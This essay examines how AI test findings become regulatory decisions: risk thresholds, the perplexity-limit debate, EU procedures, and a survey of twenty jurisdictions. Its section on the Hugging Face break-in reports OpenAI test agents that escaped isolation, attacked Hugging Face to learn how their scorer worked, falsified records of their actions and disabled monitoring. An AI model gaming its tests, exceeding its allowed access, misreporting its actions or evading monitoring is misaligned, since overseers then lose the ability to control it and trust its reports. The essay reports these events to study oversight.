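Assigning auditors at random might make their reports more honest, but someone still has to decide how to act on them. Roles are divided on the principle that experts estimate a risk and accountable officials decide whether to accept it. A British parliamentary committee has likewise said that government should decide what risk is acceptable.

### The 1983 report

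The classic source for this principle is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). During the 1970s, American agencies had often regulated chemicals on thin evidence, and their decisions on substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde had caused bitter disputes. Congress wanted to know whether separating the scientific analysis from the policy decisions would help, so the council, part of the US National Academies, set up a committee to study the question.

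The committee defined risk assessment as the use of facts to establish how a hazard affects people's health. Assessors examine whether a chemical causes a disease, how the probability of disease rises with the dose and how much of the chemical people encounter, then describe the resulting risk and its uncertainty. Risk management is the choice of what to do, based on the assessment and on economic, social and political concerns.

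The committee concluded that moving risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies was "not appropriate", although people often cite its report in support of separate scientific bodies. The basic problem was a shortage of data, which a new organisation would not fix. Assessors and regulators also needed to talk to each other, and a separate body would be slower to produce the reports regulators needed. The committee compared several agencies and found no clear advantage in any one structure, though it admitted such comparisons were difficult. It recommended better procedures, uniform guidelines for all the agencies and a board to keep reviewing the methods.

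The report therefore supports distinguishing the two tasks, but it is a poor argument for a separate safety institute. A better argument, which the committee had less reason to consider, is that most AI regulators have no testers of their own. The shortage of data is even worse for AI than for chemicals. Toxicologists can give rats increasing doses of a chemical and plot the results, but nobody has a curve relating the help a model gives to the number of attacks that follow.

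### One test result, two decisions

Suppose experts think there is a 2% chance that a new model has a certain dangerous capability. Their test detects the capability 90% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. Out of 1,000 such models, 20 would be dangerous and the test would flag 18 of them. It would also flag 49 of the 980 harmless ones. A positive result therefore raises the probability of danger to 18 in 67, or about 27%:

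(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

Suppose blocking a model costs society $1 billion in lost benefits, and releasing a dangerous one causes $20 billion of harm. Blocking is right whenever the probability of danger is above 5%, because 5% of $20 billion is $1 billion. At a probability of 27%, the expected harm is about $5.4 billion, so an official who accepts these figures should block the model.

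An official who puts the harm at $2 billion should block the release only if the probability of harm is above 50%. By that estimate, the expected harm is about $0.5 billion, so the right decision is to release. The two officials can agree on the test and the arithmetic and still give the company opposite answers.

| Harm from a dangerous release | Block above | Before the test (2%) | After a negative result (0.2%) | After a positive result (27%) |
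|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 50% | Release | Release | Release |
| $20 billion | 5% | Release | Release | Block |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | Block | Block | Block |

This test could change the decision of only the official who puts the harm at $20 billion. More evidence can still lead people to agree. If a second, equally accurate test also came back positive, and its errors were independent of the first test's, the probability would rise to about 87% and all three officials would block. In practice, a second positive result would probably raise the probability by less, because evaluators who share methods tend to make the same mistakes.

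The dollar figures also depend on difficult choices that are easy to miss. Calculating them means putting a price on deaths and treating one catastrophe as no worse than many small losses that add up to the same amount. It also means leaving out the possibility that an attack would kill people other than those who benefit from the model. A virologist has no special expertise in making these choices, but voters can at least remove a government that makes them badly.

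### Values inside the evidence

This division rests on the assumption that the 27% is a neutral fact, which experts can supply without making any policy choices. Philosophers of science have disputed that assumption for decades. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

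Rudner argued that scientists still have to make a judgment when they only report probabilities and leave others to act on them. In the example, someone has to decide that the evidence is good enough to report 27% rather than 15% or 40%. If the experts had started from a 0.2% chance of danger instead of 2%, the same positive result would have meant a probability of only about 3.5%, and even the official who feared $20 billion of harm would have released the model.

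Heather Douglas's "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) showed how early in research choices about acceptable risk arise. In one of her cases, a study of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it harmless risks leaving people exposed. Douglas argued that scientists should consider these consequences when they choose a statistical cut-off, classify data or interpret results.

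AI evaluators make similar choices, starting with which harms to test for. The UK AI Security Institute's early focus on very large harms and on weapons was reasonable, but it means officials will hear less about a model that gives millions of people slightly bad medical advice. Evaluators also choose how hard to look for harms, and a team that stops early will make the model look safer than it is.

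The choice of what counts as a positive result matters just as much. Suppose the testers in the example adopt a stricter cut-off, which catches only 60% of dangerous models but reduces false alarms to 1%. A model that tests positive now has a 55% chance of being dangerous, but the test misses eight of every 20 dangerous models, up from two.

If the regulator blocks every model that the test flags, the better cut-off depends on the size of the harm. If the harm is $20 billion, the original cut-off costs about $107 billion per 1,000 models in blocked products and missed dangers, and the stricter one costs about $182 billion. If the harm is $2 billion, the stricter one is cheaper, at $38 billion against $71 billion. Testers therefore cannot choose the better cut-off without judging how bad the harm would be, and officials were supposed to make that judgment. Testers could avoid this problem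 by reporting the full score instead of a pass or a fail, but officials would then need help to interpret it.

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, described how American regulators and their expert advisory committees negotiated over which questions were scientific and which were matters of policy. Calling a question scientific takes the decision away from politicians. Jasanoff still wanted agencies to have advisers, but her work makes it hard to believe that anyone can draw a permanent line between science and policy and expect advisers and agencies to keep to it.

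### Fixing the choices in advance

The 1983 committee had already conceded much of this. It accepted that assessors often have to infer a risk from incomplete data, and that choosing an inference method can involve policy as well as science. To address this, it proposed "inference guidelines", which state publicly and in advance which method assessors will use when the data are incomplete. For example, a guideline might specify how to estimate the effects of a low dose of a chemical from high-dose experiments.

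A guideline for testing AI models could specify how skilled an attacker the testers should assume, how many weeks they must spend trying to draw out a capability, and whether an inconclusive result counts as positive. Officials would adopt it after public comment, and testers would apply it to every model. A company that disliked a result could still argue that the guideline was wrong or misapplied, but it would find it harder to claim that the testers had invented a standard to catch its product.

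Guidelines have a mixed record. The National Research Council noted that a common set of American guidelines on carcinogens, adopted in 1979, was short-lived. AI guidelines would also go out of date much faster than those for chemicals. Testers would need permission to depart from them when a method stopped working, and each departure would give some of the policy choice back to the testers. Requiring them to publish their reasons would be a sensible compromise.

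Public guidelines are a good answer to the objection about cut-offs and effort, but a weaker one to the objection about which harms to test for, because they can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies make most of the decisions about how much risk from AI is acceptable. A risk threshold is a stated level of capability or risk that triggers a particular required action. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers that publish safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. A typical example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use biological or chemical weapons. The developer usually also decides whether test results cross the threshold.

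Most of the law lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. California's disclosure law, for example, sets no limit on the risk a developer may accept in its framework. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also define their own criteria for acceptable risk, though the AI Office can question them.

Even an honest company might set the wrong threshold. Suppose the company in the example would bear the whole $1 billion cost of blocking its model but pay for only $2 billion of the $20 billion of harm. It would minimize its own expected loss by releasing the model unless the probability of danger was above 50%, while the public would want the model blocked above 5%. Concern for its reputation or for other people might make the company more careful, but nothing in the arrangement requires it to be.

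Competition adds to the pressure on companies to accept more risk. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company may have good reasons for such a clause, since holding back its own model does little good once an equally dangerous one is available. But it also lets the least careful developer influence how much risk everyone else accepts.

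In the companies' defence, many of their thresholds exist only because no government has set any. Their frameworks also give outsiders commitments to hold them to, provided that outsiders can see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult it can be for outsiders to see it. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

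Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. When evidence is that ambiguous, people's views about how much caution is appropriate will affect how they interpret it. METR could tell the public that the redactions mattered, but readers could not judge the evidence for themselves.

### The argument over perplexity

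In late 2026 the leading developers began to discuss thresholds they might share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress and published OpenAI's own figures for it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

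Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. This would partly deal with dangers nobody has thought of, because a limit on perplexity would apply without anyone having to name the danger first. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as log-perplexity falls to between about 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

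Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they call perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

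In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a limit tied to a real milestone could hold for years, but at present there is no limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text. It does not capture what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it is trained with rewards to solve problems and carry out tasks.

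*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, on a scale of overall capability. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on how low loss could go would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

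Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that could never produce the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would find it harder to judge a company that changed its training method for reasons that might be genuine.

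Scores can be misleading even when they are reported honestly. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give the same word a probability of one quarter. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity per token is 4. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity per token is 2, although it predicts the word no better. A limit on perplexity per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test that avoids such problems.

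The third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. There is some evidence of how much they could still improve their models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a large effect. Larsen and colleagues support a limit despite its flaws, as long as a reasonable third party adjudicates it.

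Kaplan would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last measure reflects the fear that AI will improve itself without human oversight. Pachocki's measure reflects a broader fear that new and surprising capabilities will appear faster than people learn to monitor them. A government more worried about biological weapons might choose neither measure and instead limit how much help a model gives to novices.

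Each measure would restrict different models and favour different methods of training. The companies know better than anyone what the measures capture, but their expertise cannot settle which danger matters most, and they have a commercial interest in the answer. Using several measures together, as Pachocki and Kaplan both suggest, would make evasion harder. But someone would still have to decide what happens when the measures conflict, as they do about GPT-4.5 and o3. An independent auditor would have no more mandate to do so than the companies.

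## How a test result becomes a decision

Even when a government has decided how much risk it will accept, a test result has no effect until it reaches someone who can act on it. Turning a finding into an official act requires five things. The first two are a recipient with legal power over the company and a trigger, meaning a rule about which findings call for action. The recipient also needs a deadline and a duty to respond, even if only to refuse and give reasons. Finally, the company needs a right of appeal.

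### What happens when a link is missing

A finding with no designated recipient usually stays with whoever made it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys laws, guidance, strategies and bills. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions it covers on assessing systemic risk require anyone to send the assessment to a named authority.

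Without a clear trigger, people who learn of a danger have to guess whether it is serious enough to report. Singapore's framework for generative AI recommends reporting incidents above a threshold of seriousness but does not set the threshold. Other governments use older reporting systems, built for bank fraud, data breaches or cyberattacks. According to Schwab and colleagues, an AI failure that causes no suspicious transaction, data breach or service outage may trigger no report, however bad its consequences.

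The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but doesn't specify a number of days. A court could still decide that six months was an undue delay, so Schwab and colleagues go too far when they argue that nobody can breach a duty that has no stated period. But the court would decide long after the danger arose, and a company that wanted to wait another week could argue that the Act allowed it.

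Officials can be required to respond to a safety body's advice without being required to follow it. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot order changes. When it sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, however, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any part of it. AISI and CAISSI have no comparable right to an answer, so an official who receives a worrying report from either can put off a decision without telling anyone why.

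The right of appeal matters because positive test results are often wrong. In the earlier example of a fairly accurate test for a rare danger, 49 of the 67 models that tested positive were harmless. A company that could not appeal such a result would lobby against it in private, which works best for companies with political connections. The possibility of an appeal also gives officials a reason to check the evidence before they act.

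### How the EU authorises medicines

The EU's procedure for authorising medicines has all five links, and on paper it separates evidence from decisions. The European Medicines Agency gives a scientific opinion, and the European Commission issues the authorisation. Companies must use this procedure for many innovative drugs, including new treatments for cancer and rare diseases.

The agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use gives the opinion. National governments nominate most of its members, and two members lead the assessment. The committee normally sends the company its first list of questions by day 120 and pauses the assessment timetable while it waits for the answers. It then recommends that the Commission grant or refuse the authorisation, deciding by majority vote if its members cannot agree.

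| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment and opinion | The committee | 210 days, excluding the time the company takes to answer questions |
| Request for re-examination | The company | 15 days to ask, and 60 days from the opinion to give detailed grounds |
| Re-examination | The committee, led by different members | 60 days |
| Draft decision | The Commission | 15 days after it receives the opinion |
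| Final decision | The Commission, after consulting the member states | 67 days in all after it receives the opinion |
| Court challenge | The company | About two months after the decision |

If the draft decision differs from the agency's opinion, which rarely happens, the Commission must attach a detailed explanation. The agency recommended 114 medicines for authorisation in 2024 alone. The best-known refusal of a medicine it had supported was in 2012, when the Commission refused to authorise Orphacol, a treatment for two rare liver disorders, largely because it thought the company had used the wrong legal route to present its evidence. The EU's General Court annulled the refusal in July 2013, and the Commission authorised the drug that September.

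The Commission can also delay without openly disagreeing. In September 2023 the committee recommended against renewing the authorisation of Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because a further study had not confirmed that it worked. The company asked for a re-examination, and the committee reached the same conclusion in January 2024. In May the Commission sent the opinion back and asked the committee to consider more evidence. The committee again recommended against renewal, and the Commission followed its advice in March 2025, 18 months after the first negative opinion.

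A new medicine like Orphacol stays off the market until the Commission decides, so delay hurts the company and gives it good reason to complain. Translarna, by contrast, was already on sale, so delay suited the company and the families who wanted to keep using the drug. Most frontier models are in Translarna's position, because few laws require approval before release. A deadline for officials therefore matters even more for AI than for new medicines.

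The courts review the reasoning as well as the procedure. In *Artegodan*, a 2002 case about slimming drugs, the General Court held that it could not replace the experts' scientific view with its own, but could check for a "comprehensible link" between the findings and the conclusions. An AI evaluator whose report might lead to a recall would need to meet a similar standard. Benchmark scores would probably not be enough without an explanation of why they imply danger.

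Drug approval is a worse model for separating facts from values. The committee estimates how many patients a drug will help or harm, but it also judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and the Commission nearly always accepts that judgment. In practice, the experts make most of the decision and the Commission gives it legal force. This is easier to accept for medicines than for AI models, because clinical trials measure a drug's benefits and harms, and experts have no comparable measurements for AI models.

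### The EU's scientific panel

The nearest AI equivalent to the medicines committee is the panel of independent scientists that advises the EU's AI Office. The Commission appointed the panel's members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The regulation on EUR-Lex limits the panel to 60 members.

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 90*). An alert needs support from a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so a full panel of 60 would need 31 votes. The alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the company, and the panel sends it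 through a secure channel.

The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, which is a suitably low standard for a warning. The weakness is that the Commission does not have to assess the matter. Once it has informed the board of member states, it "may exercise" its powers to do so, in the wording reproduced by ai-act-law.eu. Article 90 sets no deadline for this and does not require the Commission to explain a decision to do nothing. After a medicines opinion, by contrast, the Commission must prepare a draft decision within 15 days.

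Part of the difference is reasonable, because the medicines committee reports at the end of a long assessment, while an alert may start one. Nobody should expect the Commission to order a recall within two weeks of an alert, but it could tell the panel by then whether it will investigate, and why. This would take little effort and would make alerts much harder to ignore.

Neither the panel nor the Commission had announced an alert by early December 2026. Article 90 does not require an announcement, so the panel may have issued an alert privately. The panel was also only six months old, so it had had little time to issue one.

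### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how many other governments have built these links. They studied the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Britain, Kenya and Peru. They call these jurisdictions "AI middle-powers" because none hosts a frontier developer, but each has some influence over how companies deploy frontier models. The survey excludes the United States and China.

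Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026, and did not accept summaries or news reports as evidence. They kept 101 documents that either defined general-purpose AI or addressed its particular risks. They coded the relevant sections under four headings: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. AI tools helped extract much of the text. For each provision, the researchers recorded details such as who had to act and whether it was binding. When a completed search found nothing under a heading, they recorded a "confirmed absence". Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

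The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation, but only six were in binding law. Two of the six require the company that built a model to evaluate it, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's framework act. Self-assessment was the most common method. Ninety provisions provided for it and 30 allowed for an independent evaluator, including some that allowed for both.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The researchers also counted 31 bodies that governments had created or proposed specifically for AI. Only four have enforcement powers: the AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan AI commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

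When roles are divided, the evaluator is meant to have no powers, so its lack of them isn't necessarily a fault. In South Korea, for example, the science ministry has powers to act that the safety institute lacks. Institutes' lack of powers would matter little if their findings always went to a regulator that had to consider them.

The survey suggests that this connection is usually missing too. When a provision names an independent body to watch for breaches of a prohibition, that body is always an older one, such as a court, police force or procurement ministry, and never an AI institute. Of the survey's 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, only three state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two of these are in EU law and the third covers Brazil's courts.

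Schwab and colleagues state several limits. They coded what documents require, not what officials and companies do. They recorded the powers a body has on paper, whether or not it has the staff to use them. They excluded defence and national security, where a government might act on a dangerous finding in secret. Their categories come partly from EU law, which helps explain why the EU's coverage looks the most complete. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, so the proportions do not describe the whole world.

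Guidance can have force without being law, and Japan is the clearest example. The survey lists no binding law there, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A company that ignores it may lose out in government procurement and bidding. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence, although the guidance is not formally law.

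Informal pressure can therefore give a government more influence over companies than its statutes do. But a company cannot easily appeal against guidance that is officially voluntary, and outsiders cannot tell when a ministry has quietly dropped a matter.

### One finding in Britain, the EU and the United States

Suppose an American company has just released a new model in all three places. Nobody has been hurt yet, but government testers in each place find that the model reliably helps novices plan how to produce a dangerous pathogen, and that an attacker can defeat its safeguards within an hour.

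In Britain, AISI would tell the developer and the Cabinet Office. Ministers could ask the company to fix or withdraw the model, and it would probably cooperate to stay on good terms with them. But nobody would have a legal duty to act on the finding. Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding British provisions on general-purpose AI, all in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none places a duty on model providers. If the company refused, ministers would probably need new legislation to order a recall on these grounds.

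On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient.

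In the EU, what happens to a test result depends largely on who did the testing. If contractors working for the AI Office make the finding, a body with the power to act on it already has it. An outside scientist would have to persuade the AI Office directly or win over a majority of the panel. The developer must reduce systemic risks in either case, but it might not have to report the finding as a serious incident, because no harm has occurred.

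The Commission could then investigate and use its Article 93 powers, up to ordering a recall. Before taking such a measure, it would normally have to give the developer at least ten working days to respond, though it could skip this step in an emergency. The developer could challenge the measure in the EU's courts.

In the United States, CAISSI would tell the developer and the Commerce Department, and probably tell the White House informally. No federal AI statute obliges anyone to respond or lets an agency withdraw the model. The White House could still put pressure on the company, as it did in September when it asked developers to withhold new models from British testers. Such requests, like Japanese guidance, can work without legal force.

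American states have some power of their own. California's attorney general could use the state's disclosure law if the company had broken its published safety framework or hidden information it had to report. To act against the danger itself, the attorney general would have to rely on older laws not written with AI in mind.

| | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the finding | The developer and ministers | The AI Office, which informs the member states if it acts on an alert | The developer, the Commerce Department and probably the White House |
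| Who must act | Nobody | The developer must reduce the risk, and the Commission may step in | Nobody at federal level |
| What officials can order | Nothing aimed at this danger | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Nothing under federal AI law, though a state can ask a court for an order |
| Deadline for an official decision | None | None | None |
| How the company can object | Informally | At a hearing, then in court | Informally, or in court if a state sues |

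The emergency power in the July FRONTIER Act would add several of the steps the United States lacks between a test result and a decision, including a deadline for evaluators to report a danger and a hearing for the company. The Commerce Secretary could issue an order only if the danger counted as imminent, and even then would not have to.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident that Onwurah raised tested these links in practice, although it began with an attack rather than an evaluator's finding. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software weakness. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents given them began looking for ways to cheat.

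According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Some also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked.

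KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, then invited METR to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research.

#### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, a later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

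METR also said it worried that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry had affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its conclusions, and the details it published about the agents' behaviour are unflattering to OpenAI. But the report left out much of what a court or regulator would most want to know, such as whether OpenAI had ignored earlier warnings and whether its fixes would work.

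#### The legal action

State officials began to act before METR published its report. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, citing press coverage. The Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena on 24 August, two days before the report came out (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

California announced its own formal investigation in September. It served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the attack.

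The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. California's newer disclosure law applied awkwardly to the attack because it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The law does also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

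The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation of the unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 loss-of-control incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted every customer OpenAI misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its practices is likely to matter more than the penalties.

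OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and its publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

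#### What role the outside evidence played

Several states were already pursuing OpenAI when METR's report appeared, so the report does not seem to have started the legal action. California may have used it to describe the attack. Xinhua reports that the state's complaint counts about 700 attacking agents, the same figure METR published. But the complaint's opening account of the attack does not name METR, and OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR, so the matching figure is weak evidence that the state relied on METR's work.

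OpenAI itself supplied the more damaging evidence. The company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and according to Xinhua, the complaint says it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Boone adds that the complaint cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Vinyas (2026) notes in *Vinyas's Shortform* that the suit also rests partly on the attorney general's own investigation.

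An official with legal powers obtained a figure that was outside METR's brief, but those powers also had limits. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If that is true, a regulator would need technical staff who know which records to demand and a quick way to enforce the demand.

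METR has since called for fuller investigations that would look for the cause of such behaviour in a model's training and check whether the developer's fixes address it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects these to take weeks or months. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggested that the law should require companies to submit to an investigation after any incident above a set severity.

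That would give investigators a trigger for opening an investigation and a right to the evidence, neither of which METR had. It would work best if investigators also had to send their report to a regulator, which had to respond by a fixed date, as the Secretary of Transportation must after a crash investigation. In July 2026, no American official faced a deadline for deciding whether OpenAI could resume the tests that had led to the attack.

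## Whether one body should both test and enforce

When METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in, no regulator had a duty to read it. Lawmakers could fix this by keeping testers and enforcers separate and requiring the enforcers to respond to the testers' reports. They could also give one body both jobs, so that it can order a company to deal with a danger it finds.

Supporters of separating testing from enforcement expect companies to share more with a body that cannot punish them. A developer that shows a flaw to outside testers risks some embarrassment, but if the testers could also fine it, its lawyers would want to review everything first. Separation also keeps technical staff out of political fights over whether to ban a popular product. And an agency that has already made up its mind finds it harder to distort evidence that another organisation produces.

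Supporters of a combined body worry more about what happens after the test. When the enforcer runs the tests itself, findings can't get lost between two bodies, and officials understand a test better when they work alongside the people who ran it. The public also knows whom to blame, whereas with two bodies the tester can claim that it only gave advice and the regulator can claim that nobody warned it clearly.

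Araujo and colleagues call the early institutes' close relationship with industry productive, but add that it might affect the institutes' impartiality. Taking away a tester's power to punish therefore doesn't guarantee honest evidence, because a tester that relies on a company's goodwill still has a reason to be lenient.

### What pilots tell NASA

The best evidence about candour comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

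The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a scheme in 1975 for pilots to report near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. NASA has received about two million reports.

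The scheme succeeds partly because the FAA promises not to punish people who report, and a regulator could make a similar promise about reports it received itself. The scheme also excludes accidents and crimes. It works best for small mistakes that many people make, whereas an AI company that reveals a dangerous capability may put a whole product launch at risk.

AISI's record of getting access to companies' models is mixed. In May 2026 a minister told MPs that it was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. But engagement can mean much less than full access. Wired-Gov reported that two years earlier a parliamentary committee wanted the next government to name developers that did not submit their models for testing. AISI lost access in September 2026 because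 of a White House request, not because companies feared punishment. Nobody has compared what companies tell AISI with what they tell the EU's AI Office, which could not impose fines until August 2026.

### What Congress separated in 1974

People often cite the US Atomic Energy Commission as a warning against combining roles. A 1954 law required the commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to license plants and keep them safe. In small-scale tests of a pipe break in Idaho in the early 1970s, about 90% of the emergency cooling water ran out through the break without reaching the reactor core. Critics accused the commission of playing the problem down. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, some scientists from its own laboratories testified that the cooling standards were inadequate.

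When Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it gave reactor development to a new energy research agency, and licensing and enforcement to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This separated promotion from regulation, but the same law kept testing and enforcement together by giving the new regulator its own research office to check the industry's safety claims. The nuclear case is therefore an argument for a combined body, provided that nobody also expects it to promote the industry.

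The conflict between promoting an industry and overseeing it, which brought down the Atomic Energy Commission, can also affect a tester with no enforcement powers. The American testing centre sits in the Commerce Department, and its duties include guarding against foreign regulation of American technology. Britain's AISI spent its first years in the department responsible for growing the country's technology industry. When the EU's AI Office opened in 2024, it had a unit for AI innovation alongside its units for safety and regulation. The conflict is milder in these bodies because none of them builds frontier models, whereas the Commission built reactors.

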